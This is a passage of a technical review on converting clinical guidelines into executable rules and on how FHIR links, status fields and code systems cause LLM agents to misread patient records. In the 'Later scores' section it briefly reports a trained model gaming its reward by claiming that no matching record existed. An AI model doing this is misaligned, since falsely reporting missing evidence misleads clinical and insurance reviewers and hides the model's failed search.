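The models made errors that would matter in a rule. The colorectal cancer guideline recommends screening from age 45 to 75, but GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 gave 50 to 75. These models could read only about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at once, so the researchers split each guideline into pieces. The last piece described 50 to 75 as the continuing recommendation and 45 as a newly added starting age. Current models can read the whole guideline at once, but they still have to reconcile the two statements. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 also listed diabetes as a risk factor in the guideline on screening for high blood pressure, which doesn't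 mention it.

Even a complete and accurate list of criteria is not an executable rule unless it also specifies how the criteria combine. Nine of the guidelines have criteria that must all be met, such as age, sex and smoking history in screening for an enlarged abdominal aorta. Luo and colleagues removed connecting words such as "or" from the answers before scoring, so their scores do not measure whether a model correctly identified how the criteria combine.

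### NICE guidelines as answer set programs

Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, had a model write the complete rules. Their study, published in August, covers the diagnosis and staging of pancreatic and lung cancer. The output is an answer set program, which is a list of if-then rules from which a program called a solver works out what follows for a given set of facts. A shortened version of one rule looks like this:

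```
consider_urgent_ct :-
    age_60_or_over, weight_loss,
    1 { back_pain; nausea; diarrhoea } 3.
```

The conclusion is on the left of the ":-" and the conditions are on the right. The last line requires between one and three of the listed symptoms. Changing the 1 to a 2 would turn "any of the following" into "at least two of the following".

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the rules in three stages:

1. It listed the clinical terms in the guideline and sorted them into categories such as symptoms, scans and procedures.
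2. It defined the relations between them. For example, "have" links a patient to a symptom, "offer" recommends a scan, and "offered" marks a scan that an earlier rule has already recommended.
3. It wrote the rules, with instructions to use only the terms and relations from the first two stages.

A clinician can inspect and correct the output of each stage before the next one begins. To apply the rules to a patient, the model reads a description of the patient and writes the relevant facts in the vocabulary the rules use. The solver then derives the recommendations, and a reader can trace each one to a numbered statement in the guideline.

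Every stage's prompt included six worked examples, all from the pancreatic cancer guidelines. The researchers ran two ablations, or tests with part of the method removed, to see how much the examples and the stages contributed. Without the examples, the model produced no valid programs, so the reviewers had nothing to assess. In the other ablation, the prompt kept the examples, but the model wrote the rules in a single step.

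Three clinicians compared each rule with the original statement and put it in one of five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No translation | The statement produced no rule | Advice that every regional cancer alliance should have rapid access to a type of scan |
| Correct | The rule matches the statement | The urgent CT rule above, in its full form |
| Incorrect | The rule is medically or logically wrong | A rule that reverses a condition |
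| Missing key information | The rule is incomplete but still clinically effective | "Surveillance" without the disease to watch for |
| Hallucinated content | The rule includes something the statement doesn't | A special pancreatic CT where the text only specifies a CT |

The examples for "correct" and "incorrect" are illustrative, and the others are errors Gupta and colleagues describe. Omissions were the most common problem, and hallucinations were rare. The "still clinically effective" label may understate how serious some omissions were, since the model sometimes dropped the word "urgent", which is important when a doctor suspects cancer. The model also made errors with sequence. For a recommendation to do a CT scan before draining the bile duct, it repeatedly failed to represent the drainage as a separate step.

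The three-stage method did better than the single-step method on the pancreatic guidelines. But the worked examples came from those same guidelines, and one was the urgent CT recommendation, so the model had already seen some of the answers.

Lung cancer is the fairer test because it supplied no examples. The clinicians rated 54.8% of the staged lung cancer translations correct, against 58.2% of the single-step ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.25), but with only three scores per method, only a very large difference would have been detectable. The staged method left fewer statements untranslated, which Gupta and colleagues consider an advantage because a flawed rule is easier to fix than a missing one. That holds if someone reviews every rule. Without review, a plausible but incomplete rule gives some patients the wrong advice, while a missing rule gives no advice.

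The researchers then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. Precision was 89% and recall 77%, so the program missed more recommendations than it wrongly added. The researchers attribute most of the errors to the model's extraction of facts from the descriptions, not to the rules. However, seven of the 18 misses were the same recommendation, which the program failed to produce for every patient who should have received it. This looks like a systematic fault somewhere in the process. The 20 patients activated only about 64% of the rules, so the rest were not tested.

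Nearly half of the lung cancer translations fell short, so someone has to check every rule, even though models newer than Claude Opus 4.5 may translate more accurately.

### MedGuideX

Once a guideline is a program, it can also generate training data. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, used rules to teach a model guideline logic instead of running them on patients. (MedGuideX is unrelated to the MedGUIDE benchmark.)

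They started with 841 guideline documents, mostly from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. GPT-5.4 extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations, of which 3,796 described a concrete action under stated conditions and were not duplicates. The same model turned each of these into a decision tree and checked the result, and 2,800 trees passed. A conventional program converted the trees into Python functions, 2,793 of which ran correctly and matched their trees. Each function *f* takes the patient's details *X* and returns the recommendation *Y*:

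$$Y = f(X)$$

Running a function on invented patients produces questions with known answers. Some are factual, and the model has to say what the guideline recommends for a patient with given details. In the counterfactual questions, the model is given the original recommendation and most of the patient's details, but one detail is hidden and another changes. It has to infer the hidden detail and then work out the new recommendation. Shen and colleagues trained two small open models on about 10,000 such questions.

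The larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, had its average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rise from 53.3% to 58.9%. Those benchmarks consist of diagnosis problems and exam questions, so they are weak evidence of how well a model follows criteria. A second test, closer to the task, used guidelines that were not in the training data and gave each model the relevant passage with complete patient information. Each of 100 cases had three versions: the original, one with a change that should not affect the recommendation, and one with a change that should.

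| Version of the case | Qwen3.5-9B before training | Trained on answers from the guideline text | MedGuideX-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 72% | 74% |
| Change that should not matter | 61% | 67% | 70% |
| Change that should matter | 49% | 54% | 61% |
| All versions | 58.7% | 64.3% | 68.3% |

The middle model had matching questions and the same amount of training, but its answers came from a model reading the text. The four-point difference in the last row is therefore a reasonable estimate of what running the rules added. The difference was largest where the recommendation had to change, which is also where an error could do the most harm. The reference answers came from GPT-6.1 Sol, not from clinicians, so some of them may be wrong.

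MedGuideX-9B still got almost a third of the decisions wrong when given the guideline, and its stated reasoning supported the right action in only about 60% of cases. Using a model this way also loses the main benefit of rules, because the model reads the text at the point of use instead of applying a rule that someone has checked.

The automated checks missed a fault in one of the functions. A guideline on urine samples from children recommends a catheter when the child cannot reliably give a clean sample, but the function could recommend both methods at once because this exception did not override the main rule. The function ran without errors and matched its decision tree, which had the same fault. Shen and colleagues found the fault by going back to the source text, and they don't estimate how many similar ones remain.

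### The diabetes policy as a rule

The invented diabetes policy translates into six lines. The words in capitals are terms that the policy uses or implies but does not define.

```
A  = DIAGNOSIS of type 2 diabetes
B  = HbA1c of at least 7.5% in the 90 days before the REFERENCE DATE
C1 = 90 days of METFORMIN
C2 = CURRENT eGFR below 30
D  = NO HISTORY of medullary thyroid carcinoma

criteria met = A and B and (C1 or C2) and D
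```

| Term | What the policy leaves open | Effect on the invented chart |
|---|---|---|
| DIAGNOSIS | Whether a diabetes entry is enough if it doesn't specify the type | A may depend on how the clinician recorded the diagnosis |
| REFERENCE DATE | Whether the 90 days end at the request, the decision or the first dose | The HbA1c result is 60 days old at the request, but too old if the first dose is more than 30 days later |
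| METFORMIN | Whether the patient must have been prescribed it, collected it or taken it, and whether the days must be consecutive | The 14-month-old active order satisfies C1 if an order counts, but the note about stopping after two weeks rules it out if the patient must have taken the drug |
| CURRENT | How old the eGFR result may be | The chart has none from the past year, and an older one may or may not count |
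| NO HISTORY | Whether an absence of entries is enough, and whether cancer in a relative counts | D holds if silence counts as "no history" and is otherwise unsettled |

The patient qualifies under the most generous reading. Under a strict one, C1 fails, C2 and D remain unknown, and the rule needs a way to combine unknown values. The insurer has to choose between the readings, because the logic doesn't specify which one to use and the choice determines who gets the drug.

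Translating a guideline into an executable rule can hide a choice about which patient data to use. *Automatic Generation of Executable BPMN Models from Medical Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that turns a criterion into `Diabetes == 1 and HbA1c >= 6.5`. This rule works on a table with one HbA1c value per patient. A real record may hold twenty, so someone must already have decided which one goes into the table.

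### Running the rules compared with reading the text

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared a small language model with a program of coded guideline rules, using real lung cancer records. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the rules as code, which the researchers then tested and revised. The model and the program received the same facts about each patient, including tumor stage, and each had to pick which of nine treatment scenarios matched the clinician's actual plan. The scenarios came from US and Chinese guidelines and included first treatment for metastatic disease.

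The rule program picked the right scenario for 79.9% of patients. The model's best result was 59.5%, with the guideline's entry conditions in its prompt. Asking it to reason step by step gave 58.3%, and adding nine worked examples lowered the score to 35.4%. Most of the gap came from patients with metastatic disease, for whom the program scored 86.8% and the model at most 52.1%. For other patients, the gap was about four percentage points.

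These figures probably overstate the advantage over current models. Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. The benchmarks of guideline reading showed that larger models also make mistakes with a guideline in the prompt, but nobody appears to have run this comparison with them. Rules also help less when they leave several options open. On MedGUIDE's multiple-choice questions, the rule-based system scored 69.7%, barely above the 69.4% for the best alternative with the same model, because the model often still had to choose among the remaining answers.

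The program's accuracy also depended heavily on its input. In a separate test, it matched the clinician's scenario 67% of the time when it received structured facts that a model had extracted from the record. The same rules matched only 24.7% of the time when the program instead received a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the tumor's stage.

### Benefits and objections

Rules are useful mainly because a reviewer can see why the program reached a decision. If it denies the diabetes drug, it can report that C1 failed and which entry it used, so an insurer that must give a specific reason for each denial has one. The program also always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas Luo and colleagues found that their models could give different answers to the same prompt. Experts can also review one rule before it applies to thousands of patients, instead of checking thousands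 of separate readings.

If reviewers miss an error in a rule, it affects every patient the rule covers. Such errors are easy to miss. In a worked example that Gupta and colleagues wrote for their own prompt, "aged 60 and over" became "X>60", which excludes people who are exactly 60. Claude Opus 4.5 got the threshold right in its own version of the rule. Reviewers should therefore run the code on invented patients at each boundary as well as read it. A test patient aged exactly 60 would have exposed this mistake. *CodeClinic* (2026) automates part of the work with an agent that writes Python functions from guidelines and checks them against patients whose answers are already known.

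A fair objection to this approach is that much clinical wording is vague for good reason. "Good functional status" leaves room for a physician's judgement, and a fixed threshold may exclude patients whom the guideline's writers meant to include. But a model reading the text also has to choose an interpretation, and may choose a different one for the next patient without anyone noticing. A rule puts the choice in writing, where people can dispute it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that NICE could use failed translations to find unclear recommendations before publication. This argument for rules is convincing for terms like "90 days of metformin", which the insurer could define in a sentence. It is weaker for questions that need real judgement, though a rule can pass those to a person. The system in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026) does something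 like this for insurers' coverage policies by finding the rule that applies to a procedure and sending the relevant details to a human reviewer.

Keeping the rules current is a more practical problem, because experts must review them again for each new edition of a guideline, and editions change often. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes a test on 28 cancer guidelines that Onkopedia, a German-language guideline service, updated in 2025 alone. A language model can redraft the rules in minutes, but the experts' time is the main expense. If each rule is linked to its numbered recommendation, reviewers can concentrate on the recommendations that changed and any rules that depend on them.

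The strongest objection is that many relevant facts are only in the notes. Standard CQL works on structured data, so in the invented chart it would find the active metformin order but miss the note that the patient had stopped taking it. Eapen and colleagues built a CQL engine that calls a language model whenever a rule refers to free text. The model turns the condition into a plain question, gathers relevant facts from the notes and returns true or false, and the engine then evaluates the rest of the rule. On 100 hand-written conditions about real, de-identified notes, Llama 3.1 8B was right 93% of the time and the smaller Phi-3 Mini 72%. Both are old, small models, so current ones may well do better.

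That design sensibly keeps the logic fixed and limits the model to narrow questions. But the engine returns "false" both when a note rules something out and when the note doesn't mention it. Answer set programs similarly treat any fact not in the program as false by default. For the thyroid cancer criterion, either system would treat an empty chart as "no history" and pass the patient. Developers have to add a separate value for "unknown" and write rules that handle it.

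## How FHIR spreads one clinical fact over linked resources

However the insurer reads "90 days of metformin", a program still has to find the metformin in the record. The invented chart has a metformin order with the status "active". In FHIR, that order may consist of two resources, and the word "metformin" may appear in only one of them.

### An order without a drug name

Here is the order in simplified FHIR JSON, with an invented date:

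```json
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "id": "order-1",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/pat-1" },
  "medicationReference": { "reference": "Medication/med-7" },
  "authoredOn": "2025-10-05"
}
```

The drug's name is in a separate Medication resource:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Medication",
  "id": "med-7",
  "code": { "text": "Metformin 500 mg oral tablet" }
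}
```

A programmer, or a model writing code, might expect the name inside the order and count metformin orders like this:

```python
count = 0
for order in medication_requests:
    drug = order.get("medicationCodeableConcept", {}).get("text", "")
    if "metformin" in drug.lower():
        count += 1
print(count)   # prints 0
```

The code runs without an error. `medicationCodeableConcept` is a valid field, and many records keep the drug's name there. This order doesn't have the field, so the program searches for "metformin" in an empty string and reports no orders. A correct program would take the identifier `med-7` from the order, fetch the Medication with that identifier and read the drug's name from it.

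A program that only follows the link will fail on records that keep the name in the order. Health Level Seven (HL7), the organization behind FHIR, also allows a third layout, with the Medication resource inside the order that refers to it. One patient's chart can mix these layouts, so a reliable program has to handle all three. HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest*, a draft for the next version of FHIR, merges the two fields into one, but the merged field can still hold either a code or a link.

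The links also run in only one direction, from the order to the patient and to the Medication resource. The Medication resource doesn't link back to the order or to the patient, so a program can't search directly for all of a patient's Medication resources and has to start from the orders.

### Ordered, supplied and taken

Finding the order settles less than it seems to, because HL7 uses different resources for ordering a drug, supplying it and taking it.

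| Resource | What it records | What it would show about metformin |
|---|---|---|
| MedicationRequest | An order for the drug, with instructions for taking it | A clinician prescribed it |
| MedicationDispense | Supply of the drug, usually in response to an order | The pharmacy supplied it |
| MedicationAdministration | The patient taking the drug, or someone giving it to them | The patient received a particular dose |
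| MedicationStatement | A report from the patient or a clinician that the patient has taken the drug | Somebody believes the patient took it |

The invented chart has only the MedicationRequest, which is not enough if the insurer reads C1 as requiring that the patient took the drug. Hospital nurses record each dose they give, but hardly anyone records a tablet taken at home, so the best structured evidence for a drug like metformin is usually a MedicationDispense or a MedicationStatement.

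Systems don't always keep these types apart. A patient's report of taking a drug may appear as a MedicationRequest, a MedicationStatement or both, so HL7 requires software that follows its patient access specification to search for both. HL7 acknowledges in the same specification that there is no consensus on how to list a patient's current medications. A MedicationRequest can also be an instruction not to give a drug. In the draft specification, the field `doNotPerform` marks such orders, and a program that checks only the drug's name would count one as a prescription.

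The field `authoredOn` records when the clinician wrote the order, which may be long before the patient took any of the drug. In an example from HL7, an order for 30 tablets with three repeats authorizes a total of 120. At one tablet a day, that would cover the 90 days in C1, but the order would look the same if the patient stopped after two weeks. Blood tests also have separate dates for the order and the sample. If a physician ordered an HbA1c test 95 days ago and the patient gave blood 60 days ago, the result is inside criterion B's 90-day window by the sample date but outside it by the order date.

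Models can also include an action in a written plan without ordering it. *PhysicianBench* (2026) is a set of physicians' tasks that models carry out through FHIR tools. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 included an urgent cardiology referral in its written plan but never created the ServiceRequest resource that would have ordered it. A reviewer who checked only the structured record would find no referral.

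### Status fields

A resource can have the right patient, drug and date and still describe something that never happened. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* labels the status field as a modifier, which means it can change the meaning of the rest of the resource, because some status values mark the resource as no longer valid.

| Status | Resource | Meaning | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
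| active | MedicationRequest | The order is still open | The patient is taking the drug |
| preliminary | Observation | The result may still change | The result is final |
| finished | Encounter (a visit) | The visit is over | A search for "completed" visits finds nothing, so there were none |
| not-done | Immunization, Procedure | The vaccination or procedure did not happen | It happened, because the entry has a code and a date |
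| entered-in-error | Most clinical resources | Someone made the entry by mistake | The entry is a negative result |

"Active" is the one that matters for C1. It describes the order, which can stay active until somebody changes it. In the invented chart, nobody changed it after the patient stopped taking the tablets.

According to HL7, software should not treat a resource marked "entered-in-error" as valid. The resource therefore neither supports nor refutes a claim, though the marking is easy to mistake for evidence. For example, a mistaken positive test doesn't become a negative one, as *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also notes.

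The right search term can depend on the version of FHIR. A visit that is over has the status "finished" in R4, the version that FHIR-AgentBench uses, but "completed" in the draft of R6. A program that searches for one word will find nothing on a server that uses the other, and there may be no error message.

### Visits within visits, and results without procedures

FHIR represents a visit as an Encounter, and one Encounter can be part of another. When a hospital stay covers a different period from the Encounter it belongs to, HL7 tells systems to create a second Encounter and link it to the first with the `partOf` field. A program that counts Encounters may therefore count one trip to the hospital twice. It may also count the wrong kind of visit. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that was asked how many times a patient had come to the hospital in the past year. It found two Encounters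 and answered two, but the correct answer was one because one of the Encounters was an outpatient visit. The same mistake could affect how a program applies a guideline that defines poorly controlled asthma by the number of emergency visits.

It can also be hard to predict which type of resource holds a fact. Observation covers laboratory results, vital signs, imaging findings and much else, and HL7 acknowledges that the boundary between a clinical finding and a disorder "remains a challenge". For criterion C2 in the diabetes policy, severe kidney disease might appear as an Observation with an eGFR of 25, as a Condition with a diagnosis of advanced kidney disease, or as both. The policy requires the eGFR, so the Condition alone would not be enough, but a reviewer could infer from it that a test result probably exists somewhere.

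Hospitals restrict some standard fields, add their own and leave optional ones blank, so two hospitals can record the same fact in different places. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an agent print a sample of each resource type before writing code that depends on its layout. A sample of the metformin order would have shown that the name was missing.

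### How agents did on FHIR-AgentBench

FHIR-AgentBench measures how much trouble this structure causes. Its questions come from an earlier collection that hospital staff helped write for ordinary database tables. Lee and colleagues kept the questions about single patients, reran the original database queries to get the answers, and recorded which FHIR resources each answer depends on. The patients, who also appear in *FHIRPath-QA* (2026), were mostly in intensive care or on the wards of one institution, so the benchmark provides little evidence about primary care.

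The 3 million tokens in an average patient's record are spread over about 9,000 resources, but about 80% of the questions need at most two of them. The other 20% need around 70 on average and as many as 2,257. An agent can't tell from a question's wording how many resources it will need, because the same question may need one resource for one patient and hundreds for another.

The researchers tested five agent designs, built from the three tools described earlier: one that writes FHIR queries, one that fetches whole resource types and one that runs Python. They limited every model to 32,000 tokens, about 1% of an average record. These are the results for OpenAI's o4-mini:

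| Agent design | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, writes FHIR queries | 46% | 43% | 25% |
| One pass, fetches whole types | 41% | 58% | 22% |
| One pass, fetches whole types, runs code | 41% | 58% | 33% |
| Several steps, fetches whole types | 33% | 71% | 20% |
| Several steps, fetches whole types, runs code | 35% | 68% | 50% |

The agent that wrote its own queries had the best precision and the worst recall. Its queries were often too narrow. For example, it searched for respiratory rate under a code that this hospital's data doesn't use. Agents limited to one pass could fetch only one type of resource. One of them, asked whether a patient had an ultrasound-guided procedure during the first hospital visit, found the visit but couldn't run a second retrieval to look for the procedure.

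The choice of model made less difference than the design. With several steps and code, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered between 44% and 47% of questions correctly. Qwen3 and Llama had recall of about 80%, much higher than o4-mini's, but gave slightly fewer correct answers.

The retrieval figures probably overstate the performance of all these agents. The benchmark's appendix reports 100% precision and recall for every design on the questions with no matching data. Under the benchmark's rules, an agent should get those scores only if it retrieves nothing, which is unlikely for a tool that fetches whole resource types. The scoring seems to have given full marks whatever the agent retrieved. If so, those questions, about 24% of the total, account for most of the best agent's 35% precision. On the remaining questions, its precision would be roughly 15% and its recall 58%.

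### Why running code helped

Adding code to the agent that worked in several steps raised its correct answers from 20% to 50%, while recall slipped from 71% to 68%. Both agents used the same retrieval tool, so code could only change what happened after retrieval. The results by type of question show where it helped:

| Resource type the answer depends on | Recall, no code | Recall, with code | Correct, no code | Correct, with code |
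|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 61% | 64% | 0.7% | 37% |
| Medication or MedicationRequest | 19% | 20% | 5% | 14% |
| Encounter | 99.7% | 98% | 89% | 79% |
| Procedure | 97% | 99% | 92% | 81% |
| Patient | 100% | 100% | 0% | 57% |
| None (no matching data) | – | – | 9% | 74% |

The Patient row is the cleanest comparison because precision and recall were identical with and without code. With code, correct answers rose from none to more than half.

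The most likely explanation is the token limit. Without code, everything the tool fetches goes into the model's context window, and one patient's Observations can exceed a window of 32,000 tokens. With code, the resources stay in a Python variable, and the model reads only the output of the few lines it writes to filter, sort or count them. Recall measures what the tool fetched, so it doesn't depend on whether the model could read it all.

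The results for Encounters and Procedures support this explanation. A patient usually has far fewer of these resources, so a model can often read them directly. Code made answers to questions about them worse, perhaps because it introduced errors of its own. Lee and colleagues found syntax errors and faulty logic in some programs even when the agent had fetched the right data.

About half of the 30-point gain came from questions with no matching data. Some of that half may be luck, because a program that looks in the wrong field prints 0, which is the right answer to those questions. Most of the rest of the gain came from Observations.

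Code helped little with medication questions. Agents retrieved only about a fifth of the resources these questions required, so the code often had no drug names to search.

Earlier models also struggled with calculation in a simpler setting. *ART* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered all 200 simple retrieval questions about FHIR records. They scored 28% and 64% when they had to summarize values over a 24-hour window, and 32% and 38% on questions that involved a threshold. Both models were replaced long ago, but criterion B in the diabetes policy involves much the same work of finding the HbA1c results, selecting those in the window and comparing them with 7.5%.

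### Two wrong zeros

Two of the errors that Lee and colleagues describe would be particularly harmful in a criterion check.

In the first, the agent had to count how often a patient had ostomy output after a certain date. An ostomy is a surgical opening through which waste leaves the body, and nurses measure what comes out. The agent reasonably associated an ostomy with surgery, so it fetched the patient's 98 Procedure resources. It searched them for the words "Ostomy (output)", found none and answered 0. The correct answer was 68. The measurements were in Observation resources, which the agent never checked.

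In the second, the agent had to count how many times a patient was prescribed famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, during their last hospital visit. It chose the right resource types and fetched 4 Encounters and 77 MedicationRequests. Its code then looked for the drug's name in `medicationCodeableConcept`, as in the faulty metformin program. All 77 MedicationRequests used `medicationReference` instead, so the agent answered 0 when the answer was 1.

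Zero is a plausible answer in both cases, and neither agent reported a problem. An insurer's reviewer who received the second answer would reasonably conclude that the patient had never received the drug. A simple check would have caught the famotidine error, because a program that can't read a drug name in any of 77 drug orders is almost certainly looking in the wrong place. The ostomy error is harder to catch, because the agent's code worked properly on the resources it had.

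### Later scores

The models in the original study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do somewhat better. In May 2026, Knorr and colleagues tested several models on 424 of the questions, using an agent that fetches whole resource types and runs Python. With this agent, o4-mini scored 47%, close to its original result. Gemini 3 Flash scored 52%, and GLM-5, a large open model, scored 59%.

The best result came from training a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the task, which raised its score from 20% to 77%. During training, the model attempted each question eight times, another model marked the answers, and training made the steps behind successful attempts more likely. A physician agreed with the marking model on 96% of a sample of answers, so marking errors are unlikely to explain the gain.

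That score may not carry over to another hospital. Knorr and colleagues trained and tested the model on questions from the same benchmark and on the same server, and they attribute the gain largely to its learning that server's conventions. Most of its remaining failures involved links between resources, especially the one from MedicationRequest to Medication, which it followed inconsistently. The model first learned to answer that no matching record existed, which was the easiest way to earn a reward, and only later learned to find data. Developers who train a model this way need to check that it doesn't claim evidence is missing just because the search is difficult.

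In *Why do AI Agents Fail on EHR Data?*, Ramesh (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 the raw JSON files and let it query them with SQL, a standard database language. The model answered 13 of 20 questions (65%) correctly. With so few questions, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 80%.

In a November 2026 test on 100 of the questions, *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) deliberately broke the tools, for example by making them return part of a patient's history or another patient's data. Scores were much lower, with the small open models Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-20B answering 18% and 27% correctly. Software that checked each response raised these scores to 26% and 37%, but it was not statistically clear that this worked better than telling the agents to make the same checks.

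Nobody appears to have published a full FHIR-AgentBench score for the leading models of late 2026. Results on related tasks suggest that these models would improve on 50% but still make many errors. On PhysicianBench, which requires clinical judgement as well as FHIR skills, GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 46%. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57% of the 75 tasks in *HealthAgentBench* (2026) and GPT-6 Astra completed 51%, but that benchmark covers healthcare work in general, so its scores are weak evidence of FHIR skill.

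Even strong models can fail when a task depends on unstated conventions. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all 20 examples of one type of task because the instructions didn't specify the required format. The models tested scored between 17% and 40% on the apparently simple task of finding a patient's latest blood glucose reading. The paper suggests that strict rules about answer format may be partly responsible. Hospitals have their own conventions, which a more capable model can't deduce from general knowledge. Someone has to supply them, or the agent has to inspect the data first.

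### Other ways to present the record

Developers don't have to give a model raw FHIR. They can flatten it into a table, write it out as sentences or arrange it as a timeline. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, compared these options on 200 synthetic patients. The models had to list every drug whose order had the status "active". The score is F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* in a single number:

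$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Model | Raw JSON | Table | Sentences | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 63.6% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 64.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.5% | 87.5% | 91.5% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.8% | 92.5% | 94.7% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 87.4% |

Pator concludes that developers should use sentences for models with up to 8 billion parameters and raw JSON for those with 70 billion or more. But sentences may have helped mainly because that version listed the active drugs first, under the heading "Currently active medications", so the program that wrote it had already done most of the task. With the table and the timeline, the model had to pick out the active drugs itself. The result is therefore better evidence for sorting the data in advance than for writing it as sentences.

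For the largest model, the difference between JSON and sentences was not statistically significant. The model scored poorly on the timeline partly because the marking required exact names. It often gave the right drug but added the drug's code number, and each such answer counted as both a wrong drug and a missing one.

The smaller models also left drugs out when the list was long. Mistral-7B found 96% of the active drugs for patients who had one, but 24% for patients who had 11. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed near 100% for patients who had up to 16. All these models are old, and current ones would probably do the task well in any of the four formats.

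The test also leaves out the hardest parts of FHIR. Each order contained its drug name, so the model had no links to follow, and the right answer depended only on the status field. Given the invented chart, a model with a perfect score would list metformin as a current drug because the order is active, even though the patient had stopped taking it.

Flattening can also remove information a reviewer needs. *PORTER* (2026) shows a record written as a Markdown summary, with headings for vital signs, laboratory results and past visits. A typical line gives a patient's hemoglobin with its unit, its date and the word "low". The summary is far easier to read than JSON, but it doesn't show whether the result was preliminary or final, or which resource it came from.

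Ramesh, whose company sells health-data services and training, argues for going further and building tables around clinical concepts. A table of fluid output, for example, would gather every relevant measurement in advance. This would prevent errors like the one with the ostomy if people chose the right entries for each table, but Ramesh did not test the idea.

For links and statuses, at least, a conventional program can do the work before a model reads anything. It could turn the two metformin resources into a single line:

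`MedicationRequest/order-1 | ordered | metformin 500 mg | status: active | written 2025-10-05 | no record of supply or use`

The line puts the drug's name next to the order, so the model doesn't have to follow a link to find it. The word "ordered" keeps the prescription from being mistaken for proof of treatment, and the identifier lets a reviewer check the original. None of these studies tested this exact format on real records, but it would have prevented the famotidine error.

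The last field is risky because "No record of supply or use" is informative only if the server holds such records, and many don't. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for summarizing FHIR records, treats such gaps as normal and reports the status of each group of resources alongside the summary. For metformin, the program would write "supply records not available from this server", and a reviewer would know to ask the pharmacy.

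## Coded fields and the sets of codes behind one concept

A program that follows every link correctly still has to identify what it finds, mostly by codes. In the invented chart, the two HbA1c results have codes from different lists, so a search that uses only one of those lists will miss one of the results.

### Four code systems

Four code systems cover most of the facts that a US guideline criterion refers to.

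| Code system | What it codes | Organization | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10-CM | Diagnoses, mainly for billing and statistics | A tree of chapters, categories and subcategories | E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications |
| SNOMED CT | Diagnoses, symptoms, procedures and other clinical concepts | A network in which one concept can have several parents | 44054006, type 2 diabetes |
| LOINC | Laboratory tests and other observations | Six attributes per code, such as the substance and the type of sample | 4548-4, HbA1c in blood |
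| RxNorm | Drugs | Links between ingredients, strengths, dose forms and brand names | 6809, metformin |

ICD-10-CM is the US version of the International Classification of Diseases. According to *From Documents to Spans* (2026), human coders look up a term in its alphabetic index and then check the candidate code in the main list, where notes explain what each code includes and excludes. The edition for fiscal year 2025 has 97,584 codes, of which 74,260 are specific enough to use on a bill, according to *Synthetic Hospital* (2026). Each code has one place in the hierarchy, shown by its first characters. Nearly every code for type 2 diabetes starts with E11, so a program can collect most of them by matching those three characters. The exceptions are the codes for type 2 diabetes in pregnancy, which start with O24.1.

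A SNOMED CT code number doesn't show where a concept sits in the hierarchy, and a concept can sit in several places at once. Diabetic retinopathy, for example, is both an eye disease and a complication of diabetes. Software therefore has to follow the published links between concepts to find every subtype.

SNOMED CT is also much more detailed than ICD-10. *Systematic identification of rare disease patients in electronic health records* matched 9,369 rare diseases to 6,553 SNOMED CT codes but only 575 ICD-10 codes. This affects criterion D in the diabetes policy, because ICD-10-CM has a single code, C73, for cancer of the thyroid gland. A reviewer can't tell from that code whether the cancer is medullary carcinoma or one of the more common types. SNOMED CT has a separate concept for the medullary type. Translating between the two systems can't be done mechanically, because one SNOMED CT concept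 may correspond to several ICD-10 codes and the right one can depend on the patient, as *Ontology- and LLM-based data harmonization for federated learning in healthcare* points out.

LOINC has one code for blood glucose reported by mass (2339-0) and another for blood glucose reported in moles (15074-8). RxNorm gives a 500 mg metformin tablet a different code from metformin itself, so a program looking for the ingredient has to follow the link from the tablet's code to the ingredient's.

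### From a phrase to a value set

Criterion A requires type 2 diabetes, which a clinician can record in many ways. ICD-10-CM has separate codes for different forms of the disease, including type 2 diabetes with kidney disease, with eye disease and with no complications (E11.9). A rule that checked only for E11.9 would miss a patient whose diabetes had damaged the kidneys. The rule must therefore use a value set that includes every code that counts as type 2 diabetes.

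The US National Library of Medicine keeps a public collection of value sets, the Value Set Authority Center. For *Retrieve, Then Classify*, Mukherjee, Shu and colleagues (2026) downloaded the 11,803 sets that had at least three codes. Half had nine codes or fewer, but one in twenty had more than about 300. About 80% had a title but no description, so people who reuse a set often can't tell what its author meant to cover.

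Experts can disagree widely about what belongs in a set. *Variation in Primary Care Diagnostic Codes Used to Define Health Conditions* (Kelly, MacRae and colleagues, 2026) compared published lists of Read codes, an older system that SNOMED CT is replacing in British general practice. Three lists for type 2 diabetes had 102, 105 and 645 codes. They shared 96 codes, and about 535 appeared only in the longest list. For high blood pressure, no code appeared in all eight lists.

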